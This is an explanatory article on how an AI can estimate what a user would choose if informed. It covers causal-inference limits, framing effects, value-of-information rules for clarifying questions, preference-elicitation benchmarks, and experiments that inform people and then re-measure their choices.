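# How an AI can estimate what a user would choose if informed

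## What would a user choose if informed, and why can an AI only estimate it?

An informed choice is the choice a person would make after receiving and considering specified relevant information. People often choose without that information. They buy insurance with a wrong idea of the risk, or order hiking boots without knowing that boots come in different widths. An AI that shops, books or advises for someone could therefore aim for either the choice the person makes now or the choice they would make if they knew more.

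Economists and philosophers distinguish revealed preferences, which people show through their actual choices, from ideal preferences, which they would have if they were rational and informed. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, Li (2026) writes that developers mostly train AI systems on revealed preferences, and repeats the old objection that satisfying a misinformed preference may do a person little good. Aiming at the informed choice avoids that objection, but in most cases the person has not made that choice, so the AI has to estimate it.

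An AI can try to estimate what a person would choose if informed without settling whether that choice is best for them, which philosophers dispute. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that satisfying someone's informed preferences is what makes them better off. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Fumagalli is answering, holds that working out what people would prefer if informed is a different task from working out what is good for them.

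### A health plan and some notation

Suppose a user buys health plan B, which costs 600 a year more than plan A but saves her 2,000 if she goes to hospital that year. She doesn't know that her chance of a hospital stay is 20%. What would she choose if she knew?

The arithmetic gets part of the way. In a year without a hospital stay, plan B leaves her 600 worse off than plan A would have. In a year with one, it leaves her 1,400 better off. Weighting the two by their chances gives

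0.8 × (−600) + 0.2 × 1,400 = −200,

so plan B costs her 200 a year more on average. It would break even only at a chance of 600/2,000, or 30%. A user who cared about nothing except average cost would switch to plan A. But people knowingly buy insurance that costs more than it returns on average, and 200 a year may be a price she would happily pay to avoid a large bill. Her purchase fits an exaggerated idea of the risk, and it fits a strong dislike of big bills just as well.

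Write Y(k) for the choice a given person would make after information package k. A package here means the particular facts, together with their wording, their order and the time the person gets to think. Y(0) is the choice with no added information. In the example Y(0) is plan B, and the AI can read it off the purchase record. If k is something small, such as one sentence giving the 20% figure, the AI can sometimes observe Y(k) too, by sending the sentence and waiting to see whether the user changes plan. Y(full), the choice after all the relevant information, nobody ever observes, which also makes any estimate of it hard to test. (People are not perfectly consistent, so it is often better to read Y(k) as a probability: after the same sentence, on different days, she might pick plan A seven times out of ten.)

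### Why the comparison never comes out clean

The notation comes from the statistics of cause and effect. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defines the effect of a treatment on a person as the difference between the response they would give with the treatment and the response they would give without it. Nobody can observe both responses in the same person, which Holland calls the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. His example is a ten-year-old who spends a year on either a new arithmetic course or the standard one. Whichever course she takes, her score on the other is counterfactual, meaning the score she would have had under conditions that did not occur.

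An AI could try to observe both choices by recording Y(0), giving the user the package, and then recording Y(k). Holland allows this kind of before-and-after comparison under two assumptions. The response must not depend on when it is measured ("temporal stability"), and the earlier condition, including the act of measuring, must not alter the later response ("causal transience"). A light switch satisfies both. Turning it on and then off leaves the room as dark as before.

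A user who has learned that her chance of a hospital stay is 20% cannot go back to not knowing it. The AI can therefore observe Y(0), her choice without the information, only before it informs her. Nor can it show her one package of information, erase it from her memory, and test another. Observing her choice first also has a problem, because choosing can change what she prefers. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often come to value an option more once they have chosen it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. A user who bought plan B last week may now read the facts about it more favorably than she would have the day before she bought it.

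Holland's other solution, the statistical one, is to give different packages to different people at random and compare the averages. The averages can be very accurate, but Holland warns that if the effect varies a lot between people, the average may be irrelevant to the one person of interest, however carefully anyone estimates it. This warning applies to an AI serving a single user.

It is also unclear what "full information" means. Taken literally, full information about the health plans would include whether the user will go to hospital this year. She would then choose plan B if she will and plan A if she won't, which reveals nothing about how she weighs a 20% risk. Someone has to decide which information is relevant and knowable. Even that is more than a person can take in, since it includes the policy documents, the hospital's prices, her own medical history and what it is like to open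 a bill for 2,000. This is why the definition of ideal preferences that Fumagalli takes from Sunstein and Thaler requires unlimited cognitive abilities as well as complete information.

Several philosophers doubt that a fully informed counterpart would be a useful guide. According to Fumagalli, Don Loeb thinks the counterpart would differ so much from the actual person that its motives might have no bearing on her good, and Connie Rosati thinks the actual person might not recognise its judgments as having authority over her. Fumagalli rejects ideal preferences as untenable and defends the more modest idea of informed preferences, formed on accurate information and considered judgment. On his account, information comes in degrees, and the amount required can differ with the person and the choice. Informed preferences seem the right target for an AI too. A larger package of information removes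 more mistakes but makes the imagined chooser less like the user who has to live with the plan, so the AI should say which package k its estimate assumes.

Practical obstacles can also keep the user from being informed. She may be unconscious, asleep while her software agent is buying something, or facing an enrolment deadline in ten minutes. She may also reasonably not want to spend an evening reading about a difference of 600. In all of these cases she doesn't receive even a small package of information, so the AI has to estimate Y(k) without observing it.

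### The same facts, different answers

The same facts can lead to different choices. *The Effect of How Outcomes Are Framed on Decisions about Whether to Take Antihypertensive Medication* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomised trial run through a Norwegian television health programme. The 1,528 participants imagined being a 40-year-old man with newly diagnosed high blood pressure and decided whether to take medication for it. Without treatment, about 70 in 1,000 such men would develop cardiovascular disease over ten years. The researchers assumed that the medication cuts this risk by a fifth, which would spare about 14 of the 70.

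One group decided with no information about benefits or drawbacks. The other three groups each read the same account of the drawbacks and one of three descriptions of the benefit. Then everyone saw all three descriptions and a longer explanation, and decided again.

| What participants saw first | Would take the medicine | Would take it after seeing everything |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 80.3% | 52.6% |
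| How many fall ill over ten years | 66.4% | 45.8% |
| How many fall ill per year | 62.8% | 48.9% |
| How many stay well over ten years | 55.9% | 39.7% |

Giving participants some information rather than none made a difference of 14 to 24 percentage points. Among the informed groups, describing the same benefit in terms of the sick or the healthy changed the figure by about ten points. The last column shows that the groups were still 13 points apart at the second decision, when all participants had received the same material, so enough information may not remove the effect of framing. Because participants were randomly assigned to groups, the gap most likely comes from either the first description or having already given an answer. The trial cannot separate these, but both are effects of order, so the definition of k should include it.

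Of the participants who first said yes to the medicine, 34.6% changed to no, while 10.0% of those who first said no changed to yes. Some of these changes are probably inconsistency, but they also suggest that information doesn't affect everyone in the same way. The participants were volunteers imagining a patient, and 59% had been to university, so these percentages should not be applied to a real clinic.

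The choice of a health plan can have the same problem. "One in five people like you will go to hospital this year" and "four in five will not" state the same fact, but the user might choose a different plan depending on which one they read. Kanwal and Tran cite many experiments in which people's expressed preferences shift with the wording and order of the questions, and with whether the researcher asks them to choose, rate or price the options. They conclude that eliciting a preference already influences it.

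The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has a useful way to picture this, which he calls one-step hypotheticals. Each is a hypothetical about what a person would judge if a brief intervention, such as a friend's question or an email, got them to consider something they weren't thinking about. The intervention is short so that the answer reflects the person and not the influence of whoever is asking. Many such interventions are possible for any one topic, and they may lead to different judgments.

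Stuart Armstrong's *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (2019) works this through with made-up numbers for someone pricing a small violin. The person gives widely varying prices when asked at different times and in different words. The mean, about 5.5, is one possible estimate, but the prices vary with the time of day and with whether the question accurately describes the violin as handmade. Giving the evening answers extra weight, because there are fewer of them, would raise the average slightly. Or the morning answers may represent the person better. Their liking for handmade things may be deep, or the word may only give them a brief good feeling. The prices alone do not settle which of these is right, and Armstrong thinks it depends on the person's preferences about their own preferences.

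In practice, Armstrong says, the AI could ask one question, maybe two, before the asking changed the person's attitude to the violin and tainted any further answers. His partial remedy is for the AI to learn from questions about other objects how the person's answers shift. If the person prices those objects differently in the evening, or reacts to particular words in their descriptions, the AI can apply the same correction to its single violin answer. tailcalled, a commenter on the post, asked whether the later answers are really the tainted ones, since opinions usually get better when people think for longer. Those answers are contaminated as evidence of the person's unprompted attitude, but they may be the best evidence available of what the person would choose if informed.

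Fumagalli describes an alternative to averaging the spread, from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. They count one option as unambiguously better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If the choice changes with conditions that should not matter, they leave the question open, unless some of the choices rest on a demonstrable mistake about what the options are. On this approach, if the health-plan user would pick plan A under every fair wording of the 20% figure, the AI has an answer. If her choice depends on the wording, the AI's finding is that her informed choice is indeterminate at this level of detail.

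### False beliefs and unformed preferences

The likely width of the spread depends on what the user is missing. She may have a settled attitude to money and risk but be wrong about a number. Suppose she would accept an average loss of up to 100 a year for the protection plan B gives. At a true chance of 20%, the average loss is 200, so she switches to plan A when she learns this. If her limit had been 300, she would have kept plan B. In both cases she already had the preference, and correcting her belief is enough to produce the informed choice. Wording may still influence her, but her existing preference limits its effect.

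Another user may never have considered how she feels about a sudden large bill. Telling her how likely one is would not correct her preference, because she has not formed one. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone buying hiking boots who does not know that the depth of the lugs (the studs on the sole) affects which terrain is safe. Asking them what lug depth they prefer is pointless until they learn why it matters.

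CoPref models a user who forms preferences during a conversation. It starts from the set F of all the features of a product that someone might care about. The user's preference state at turn t, S_t, is the part of F on which they have formed a preference so far. Most earlier work assumed an expert user, for whom S_t equals F from the start. In CoPref, S_t begins nearly empty and grows. A plain question is enough for the user to form a preference on some features, such as price. For others they need to see examples, and for a few they need a technical explanation, such as how two fabrics differ.

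To check this against people, Saracay and colleagues had 25 participants imagine buying a sweater and state a preference on ten features, with the option of requesting examples or an explanation first. All 25 needed help on at least one feature. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same category for everybody, so an AI cannot tell from the topic alone whether a user has a false belief or an unformed preference. The study was small, counted any written answer as a formed preference, and did not test whether participants would have given the same answer after different examples.

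CoPref assumes that each user has a target item in mind, whose features determine what the user will turn out to prefer, so the conversation uncovers an answer that already existed. Kanwal and Tran go further and hold that interaction partly creates the preference. If they are right, then for a user who has never thought about large bills, Y(k) still has a value for each particular k, but those values may vary widely, and there is no single informed choice behind them. The AI then partly determines the answer when it picks the package.

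### Four routes to an estimate

An AI can estimate Y(k) in four ways. It can ask the user clarifying questions about what she wants before it acts or advises. It can give her the information and observe her revised choice. It can build a model from past behaviour, either her own or that of people who knew more when they chose. Or it can have a language model simulate her choice.

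## Which questions should an AI ask, and can an uninformed user answer them?

Asking the user is the most direct way to estimate what she would choose if informed. She cannot report that choice because she has not made it, but she can report what she believes and cares about, and the AI can base its estimate on that. A clarifying question improves the estimate only if users who would make different informed choices would also give different answers.

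She may have bought plan B because she is misinformed about the risk, in which case she would choose plan A if she knew the actual risk, or because she values peace of mind, in which case she would keep plan B. The AI assigns these explanations probabilities of 60% and 40%. If it acts immediately, its best choice is plan A, which has a 60% chance of being right.

The obvious question is "Which plan do you want?", and it is useless here, because both kinds of user say plan B. The AI learns more by asking how likely she thinks a hospital stay is. A misinformed user will probably name a figure above 30%, the break-even point for plan B, and a user who is paying for peace of mind will probably name a lower one. Say that each kind of user answers in the expected way 80% of the time. Among 100 users like her, the answers would divide like this:

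| | Says above 30% | Says 30% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformed (60 users) | 48 | 12 |
| Peace of mind (40 users) | 8 | 32 |
| AI's best choice | Plan A | Plan B |

After a high answer, the AI picks plan A and is right for 48 of 56 users. After a low answer, it picks plan B and is right for 32 of 44. In total, it is right for 80 of 100 users, compared with 60 if it hadn't asked.

The value of information of a question is the expected improvement in a decision from learning the answer, before subtracting the time and trouble of asking. Here it is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, on a scale where the right plan is worth 1 and the wrong plan 0. The AI should ask if the time and trouble to the user come to less than 0.20 on that scale. To put this in money, suppose the two kinds of user have the limits used earlier, 100 a year for the misinformed and 300 for those who value peace of mind. Each is then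 100 a year better off with the right plan than with the wrong one, so the answer is worth 20 a year. That easily justifies a ten-second question, though perhaps not a half-hour interview.

### Scoring a question

The general procedure has five steps:

1. The AI lists the things the user might want and gives each a probability.
2. For every question it could ask, it predicts how each kind of user would reply.
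3. For every possible reply, it works out what the probabilities would become and which decision would then be best.
4. It averages the quality of those decisions over the possible replies, then subtracts the quality of the best decision it could make now and the cost of asking.
5. If any question scores above zero, it asks the best one, updates the probabilities on the actual reply and returns to step 2. Otherwise it acts.

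As Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define it, the value of asking a question q is

V(q) = E_r [ max_d E(U(d) | r) ] − max_d E(U(d)),

where r is the reply, d is a decision, U(d) is how good that decision is for the user, and E is an average weighted by probability. The term on the left is the expected result of deciding after the reply, 0.80 in the example. The term on the right is the expected result of deciding now, 0.60.

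To update by Bayes' rule, the AI multiplies the old probability of each type by the chance that this type would give the reply, then rescales the results to add up to 1. After a high answer, "misinformed" gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and "peace of mind" gets 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, which rescale to 86% and 14%. For "Which plan do you want?", the chance of hearing "plan B" is 1 for both types, so the probabilities stay at 60% and 40%.

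On this definition, a question that places no burden on the user can't lower the expected value of the AI's decision, because the AI could ignore the reply. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. They assume that a question changes only what the AI knows, not the value of each decision to the user, and that the AI correctly predicts how often each type of user gives each reply.

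Either assumption can fail for an uninformed user. Being asked may change what she wants, as the experiments on wording and order suggest. The 80% figure may also be wrong. If her reply indicated the right type only 60% of the time, asking would not help. If she answered at random, an AI that relied on the 80% figure would pick the right plan half the time, which is worse than not asking. The figure is hard to check because the AI never sees the fully informed choice. It could inform some users after questioning them and count how many changed plan, but that is a different method with its own problems.

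### When to stop

A system should stop asking questions when no remaining question could improve the decision enough to justify asking it, even if the system is still quite unsure about the user. Suppose the AI had started at 90% for "misinformed". A low answer to the hospital question would reduce this to 69%, and a high answer would further support plan A. The AI would pick plan A either way, so asking the question would not improve the decision.

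Many systems instead choose questions by information gain, the average amount by which a reply reduces uncertainty. By that measure the question still scores 0.10 bits at 90%, compared with 0.27 bits at 60%, so a system designed to become certain about the user would keep asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared this rule with the value-of-information rule on ambiguous factual queries, using a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The value-of-information rule reached its best score for correct answers, 0.55 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 questions. The information-gain rule took up to nine questions and stayed below 0.54. The difference in correctness is tiny, so the main benefit of the value-of-information rule is that it needs fewer questions.

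A system that calculates only one question ahead can also stop asking too early. In the 90% case, low answers to two independent questions, each 80% reliable, would reduce the probability of "misinformed" to 36% and change the decision. The pair therefore has value, although neither question does alone. Looking further ahead takes much more computation, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list the one-step view as a limitation of their method.

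A simpler test needs no probabilities. An AI needs to ask only if no single action suits every preference the user might have. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, built 4,320 tasks on this principle, such as choosing an apartment for a group when one person's ranking is incomplete. In half of the tasks, an action was already justified. GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of next step 92.6% of the time, and 303 of its 321 errors came on tasks where it could have acted, as did 468 of Claude 5 Sonnet's 551 errors. Many of these errors may come from the instructions, however. On a related set of matched pairs, in which only one task in each pair needed an intervention, spelling out the required form of the response raised the share of pairs that Astra got entirely right from 77% to 98%.

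Nguyen-Hien and colleagues saw the opposite tendency in GPT-5.4 mini, which asked very few questions about ambiguous queries and even fewer when they gave it more time to reason. The two kinds of task are too different to compare directly, but the models did not reliably judge in either whether an answer would change what they should do.

### Language models that write the questions

In older systems, a designer had to list the possible preferences or collect a pool of examples before the questioning began. A language model can write the questions itself. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) prompted one to ask a clarifying question when it classed a request as ambiguous. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the broader task of learning a person's preferences through open-ended conversation. GPT-4 wrote its own questions for five minutes,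 then predicted how the person would judge new cases. The 388 participants were spread over three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some participants answered GPT-4's questions, while others wrote a short description of their preferences or labelled examples.

In six of ten comparisons, GPT-4 made better predictions from participants' answers to its questions than from their written descriptions. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the descriptions in every subject, though the study was too small to rule out chance as the explanation for the difference on the moral question. Participants generally found answering questions no harder than writing a description.

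The email task is the most relevant to informed choice, because predictions based on participants' written descriptions were slightly worse than predictions made with no information. The difference may be noise, but some participants stated rules they did not follow. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk and then accepted one ending in .edu. Asking about a concrete address would have caught this. So when a general preference is easy to misreport, an AI can learn more by asking about particular cases.

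Li, Tamkin and colleagues also checked whether talking to GPT-4 had changed what people wanted. They found no overall difference between the judgments of participants who had answered its questions and those of participants who had written a description. This is reassuring about group averages, but changes in individuals could have cancelled out. Most people also already have views on what they like to read, which may make those preferences harder to change.

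In that experiment, GPT-4 followed an instruction to ask informative questions, but the system didn't calculate how useful an answer would be. REVOIR, a method by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, adds this calculation. A language model makes several guesses about what the user wants and rates how well each fits the conversation so far, and the method converts these ratings into probabilities. The model then drafts several questions. For each question, it simulates the user's reply under every guess, drafts a response to each reply, and scores the responses. It asks the best question if the expected gain exceeds a threshold for the user's effort. The user can set this threshold, for instance as the number of words she is willing to read and write.

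ADAPT is a text simulation in which a household assistant prepares meals for someone with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When its prompt included some example users, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences in this simulation. A model trained to ask questions in this setting satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six points better than a system that always asked. Both REVOIR and the trained model used Llama 3.1 70B, which is now old, so the comparison between methods matters more than the absolute scores.

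All the users in these tests were language models playing a person who knows what she wants. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made some of them inattentive and found that REVOIR still worked reasonably well, but being inattentive is different from being misinformed. When the simulated users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR asked fewer questions, because acting first and accepting a correction was less burdensome. This makes sense if the user can recognise a mistake, but a user who wrongly believes she will probably go to hospital would mistakenly change plan A to plan B.

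### Starting from other people's preferences

The calculation needs starting probabilities, such as the 60% and 40% in the example, and for a new user an AI can get these only from data about other people. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called CAPE, which learns how preferences are related from the complete preference profiles of many users. When a new user answers a question, CAPE updates its estimate of all the user's preferences, including those it never asks about, and then picks the next question by information gain. For example, if a user rejects a conversational tone, CAPE may next ask whether they want formal definitions.

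Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on how simulated users wanted an AI to explain medical, mathematical and other problems. They used a scale where a generic response scores 0% and a response written with the user's full profile scores 100%. After five questions, CAPE averaged 80.8%. A language model trained to ask questions by trial and error (reinforcement learning) averaged 68.5%.

A system that asked nothing and gave everyone a response suited to the average user scored between 72% and 82% depending on the subject, or about 75.5% on average. CAPE's five questions therefore added about five points, and the trained questioner did worse than the system that asked nothing. Choosing the questions adaptively rather than at random saved about one question per user. Most of the benefit came from knowing which preferences tend to occur together.

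An AI's choices can be good on average but wrong for everyone in one group. In the health-plan example, picking plan A without asking is right for every misinformed user and wrong for every user who values peace of mind. If the AI asks the hospital question first, it picks the right plan 80% of the time for each group. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) studies this trade-off in a mathematical model with two groups of users who have mostly opposite tastes. The AI asks about k of a user's n preferences and guesses the rest from the group she seems to belong to. Her benefit is n − k − B, where B is the number of wrong guesses, so each question lowers her benefit by as much as a wrong guess does.

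In this model, asking no questions sometimes gives the highest average benefit, but the guesses then favour the majority. A designer who also cares about inequality between users should ask more. This applies to informed choice because a user with an unusual but settled attitude to risk makes much the same purchases as a user who has made a common mistake. The model assumes that users know their own preferences, so its results on the benefit of asking apply only to people who can answer.

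### What answering does to the user

Asking a question has drawbacks beyond the time it takes. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. Half of them answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the other half received it straight away. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the scenario. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether she wanted to install it herself, then recommended a self-install lock that took two weeks to arrive.

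| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted all recommendations unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted correct ones unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty ones unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance was justified. The recommendations followed the participants' answers, and requests for changes based on personal taste fell from 19% to 11% of cases. But participants also accepted more faulty recommendations, especially when the fault was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about (60%, against 43% when it was elsewhere). They felt better understood but did not report more trust in the assistant. The experiment cannot separate the effect of being asked from the effect of receiving a recommendation that reflects the answers, because the two always came together.

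This weakens the most convenient check on an estimate, which is whether the user accepts it. If the AI asks the health-plan user two questions and she then agrees to plan A, she agrees partly because the AI asked her questions. The AI would have better evidence if she could also explain why plan A suits her, or if she noticed when it proposed the wrong plan.

### Questions the user cannot answer

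Clarifying questions work best when the person already knows the answer. Pranav M R and colleagues tested them under almost ideal conditions, with 76 people who tried to recreate pictures by describing them to an AI while the target picture stayed in view. The AI was either an ordinary small language model or the same model after training with simulated users. In training, the researchers removed details from a full description and rewarded the model for recovering them through questions. People answered an average of 2.81 questions per picture with the trained model and 4.90 with the ordinary one, and they got slightly closer matches with the trained model. The study shows with real people that a model can learn to ask fewer and better questions.

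The health-plan user has no such picture to look at. Saracay and colleagues designed CoPref for users like her. They call a feature a search feature if the user can answer a plain question about it, an experience feature if she needs examples first, and a credence feature if she needs an explanation first. A sweater's neckline is an experience feature for someone who doesn't know which neckline they like until they see several.

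The terms come from economics. A buyer can check a search quality before buying and discovers an experience quality by using the product, but may be unable to judge a credence quality even afterwards. The economists' experience features are harder to judge in advance than those in CoPref, since seeing a picture of a sweater is not the same as wearing it. The yearly price of a health plan is a search feature. How much a bill for 2,000 would bother the user is closer to an experience feature, and the AI could show her what she would pay under each plan in a good year and in a bad one. If one plan covers only certain hospitals, she may need an explanation before she can say whether that matters to her.

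In the sweater study with 25 people, participants could reply to each question in four ways: a direct answer, "I don't care", a request for examples, or a request for an explanation. 44% of participants asked for both examples and explanations, while the other 56% asked for only one of the two. Saracay and colleagues recruited the participants by word of mouth and estimate that most were under 30. Participants had to decide at once which kind of help they needed, although someone might realise they need an explanation only after seeing examples. The study is good evidence that ordinary shoppers cannot answer some plain questions, but much weaker evidence for its exact success rates of 85% for examples and 75% for explanations.

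Saracay and colleagues built a benchmark called CoShop to test how AI systems cope with this. It has 300 simulated users, based on the records of real people who bought clothes or rated films and books. Each user's target item is the last thing the real person bought or rated highly. The AI talks to the user for up to five turns, searches a catalogue of roughly 27,000 to 39,000 items, and recommends five. The user picks one, judging only by the features on which she has formed a preference. The AI succeeds if she picks the target.

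Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received all the user's preferences at the start, but 27.6% of the time when it had to learn them in conversation. Part of the drop comes from having to hold a conversation at all, and GPT-5.2's results give an idea of how much. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time when users could answer any question about their preferences, and about half as often (27.7%) when users needed examples or an explanation to answer questions about some features.

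The transcripts suggest why. GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine questions per conversation and used a fifth of its questions to confirm things users had already made clear. All the models showed example items, but often described only the features the user already knew about. None volunteered explanations of technical features, even though their instructions summarized the three kinds of feature. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's item descriptions with complete ones, its users formed preferences on 61% of the relevant features, up from 44%, and its success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Giving two of the models the user's past ratings or purchases helped very little.

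These models are a generation older than GPT-6 Astra, and newer ones may do better. The benchmark's assumptions also raise the scores in some ways and lower them in others. Its users form a preference after a single suitable example or explanation and never forget it or change their minds, which makes the task easier than it would be with people. But an AI fails if it finds something the user would like just as much as the target. The software that decided which features a message had mentioned identified the features in questions correctly only 74% of the time.

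CoShop's way of sorting features is also questionable. It relies on past behaviour, and treats a feature as a credence feature if its value is rare in the catalogue or one the user tends to avoid. As a result, it classifies a book's author as a credence feature for all 100 readers, although few people need a technical explanation to name an author they like. The fall from 94.3% to 27.6% is therefore better evidence that the models rarely teach users anything than of how often real shoppers would end up with the wrong product.

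The value-of-information formula still works when a user can't answer a question, as long as the AI predicts that she can't. If she has no preference on some feature, her reply to a plain question about it gives the AI almost no information, so the formula gives the question a value near zero. An AI that assumes every user is an expert will overrate such questions, and may then mistake a user's polite guess for a real preference. Letting users say "I'm not sure" is an easy safeguard, and that answer shows the AI that the user needs help before it asks again.

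An AI that looks only one step ahead undervalues explanations. Explaining what a hospital network is takes the user's time and doesn't immediately reveal what she wants. The benefit comes one step later, when she can answer a question that would have meant nothing to her before. To value the explanation properly, the AI has to score it together with the question that follows. Because the AI has also informed her, her answer is evidence of what she prefers after that particular explanation.

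## What is learned by informing the user and seeing whether the choice changes?

To find out what the health-plan user would choose if she knew that her chance of a hospital stay is 20%, the AI can tell her and ask again. It then observes Y(k), her choice after information package k, and doesn't have to infer it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record her choice.
2. Give her the package.
3. Check that she has understood it.
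4. Record her choice again.

The AI learns more if it also asks the most a user would pay. Suppose the two users from the earlier example, who would accept average losses of 100 and 300 for plan B's protection, both think their chance of a hospital stay is 40%. They expect plan B to save them 0.4 × 2,000 = 800 a year in bills, so they would pay up to 900 and 1,100 extra for it. When they learn that the true chance is 20%, the expected saving falls to 400, and they would pay at most 500 and 700. Both took in the fact and lowered their maximum by 400, but plan B costs 600 extra, so only the first user's choice changes.

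Asking each person before and after informing her shows how her own choice changes, but her first answer can affect her second. She may stay with plan B to avoid looking inconsistent, or switch because she guesses that the AI told her the figure to change her mind.

The alternative is Holland's statistical solution, in which chance decides who gets the package. The AI asks each person only once, so nobody has an earlier answer to defend, and seeing only one version makes the purpose harder to guess. But the averages don't show individual changes. If 60% of the uninformed users choose plan B and 50% of the informed ones do, the information changes the choice of at least one user in ten. The true share could be much larger, because some users may switch in each direction.

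### A light-bulb experiment that combined both designs

Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, combined the two designs. They gave 1,533 Americans $10 each to spend on either one energy-saving fluorescent bulb or four traditional incandescent bulbs. Each participant made 15 choices between the two packs at different prices, and the price at which they switched showed how much more they would pay for one pack than for the other. Participants then read two screens of information and made the 15 choices again. The researchers picked one choice at random, shipped the chosen bulbs and charged for them, so participants had a reason to answer honestly.

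Informed participants read that eight years of light cost $56 with incandescent bulbs and $16 with a fluorescent one, including electricity and the bulbs themselves. A control group read about the number of light bulbs in American buildings and about sales trends. At equal prices, about 77% of the informed participants chose the fluorescent bulb, 12 percentage points more than in the control group. The information raised the amount people would pay for the fluorescent bulb, relative to the incandescent pack, by an average of $2.30.

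Allcott and Taubinsky tested for the two weaknesses of before-and-after designs. Some participants skipped the first round of choices, and some read about the fluorescent bulb's drawbacks (it contains mercury and warms up slowly) as well as its lower cost.

| Groups compared | What the comparison tests | Difference in price for the fluorescent bulb |
|---|---|---|
| Cost information or irrelevant information | The effect of the information | $2.30 (± 0.73) |
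| Second round only or both rounds | Whether the first answer holds people back | −$0.44 (± 1.49) |
| Savings only or savings and drawbacks | Whether people try to please the researchers | $0.35 (± 1.10) |

Participants who skipped the first round ended up with slightly lower prices, not the higher ones we would expect if giving a first answer had held people back. The margin of error is wide, so a first answer could still have lowered prices by about a dollar, which would be large next to an effect of $2.30. The test for whether people were trying to please the researchers is more convincing than it looks, because learning about mercury should itself make the bulb less attractive and so widen any gap caused by trying to please. A small gap therefore suggests that both effects were small.

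About 90% of the control group changed their price by $2 or less between rounds, although they had learned nothing relevant. A user's before-and-after change includes the same kind of noise. If the AI informs one person and her price rises by $2, it cannot be confident that the information caused the rise. The AI can estimate the noise by asking other users the same question twice without giving them relevant information in between. This measures their test-retest consistency, which is how often people give the same answer when asked again later.

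### Checking that the information got through

The cost screen ended with a question about how much more the incandescent bulbs would cost over eight years. On the first attempt, 64% of participants typed the correct answer, $40. The others got a prompt to try again and then saw the answer, and by the end 89% of participants had typed it. Participants may have understood the screen less well than these answers suggest. In a survey at the end of the experiment, only about 30% of the informed participants gave a figure for the electricity savings that matched the screen, even though Allcott and Taubinsky also accepted answers that included the price of the bulbs.

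The participants who gave a matching figure had raised their price by 34% more than the informed group as a whole. They may have been more interested in the subject from the start, so the gap does not prove that better understanding would have moved everyone else as much. But it does suggest that people often make the second choice after only partly absorbing the information. An AI should therefore check understanding later with a new question, such as "Out of 100 people like you, how many will go to hospital this year?", rather than only asking the user to repeat a number on the screen.

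### Why the average effect is not enough

An information package can move the average choice in the right direction while making many individual choices worse. *When do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a health warning on sugary drinks. Average consumption falls, but nobody is better off, because people who pay no attention to their health ignore the warning, and people who were already drinking a sensible amount overreact and give up a drink they enjoy.

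To measure this, they asked 1,267 car owners how far they drove, what they paid for fuel, and what they would pay each year to lease various cars if fuel were free. Subtracting each person's fuel costs from the last answer gives what that person should be willing to pay, by their own account. Participants then chose between a car that gets 23 miles per gallon and one that gets 30, first without a label and then, except in a control group, with one of four fuel-economy labels. Before seeing a label, participants overvalued the 23-mpg car by an average of $135 a year. The labels reduced the amount they were willing to pay for it by $59.

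The effects varied widely around that average. Write the change in a person's price as τ + ε, where τ is the effect of the label and ε is the noise that comes from answering twice. The control group's changes consist only of ε. If the noise is equally large in both groups and unrelated to the label's effect, then

Var(τ) = Var(change with a label) − Var(change without one).

This gives a standard deviation of $174, three times the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, as Allcott and colleagues assume, the labels pushed about 37% of people towards the less fuel-efficient car. The labels also didn't have a clearly larger effect on people who had overvalued that car by more. In the researchers' model, which also counts damage to the climate, labels that moved everyone by the same $59 would have produced a benefit of $4.36 per car per year, while the real labels produced a loss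 of 7 cents.

A second experiment, with 2,619 people choosing between sugary and sugar-free drinks, had similar results. Health labels reduced the price people would pay for a 12-pack of sugary drinks by an average of $0.43, with a standard deviation of $0.86. Graphic warnings had the largest average effect, but their effect on people who said they "definitely" drank sugary drinks more often than they should was only about a third of their effect on everyone else. Participants could receive the drinks they chose, whereas the car leases were hypothetical. However, the researchers had to estimate each person's mistake from questions about nutrition and self-control, which is a much rougher measure.

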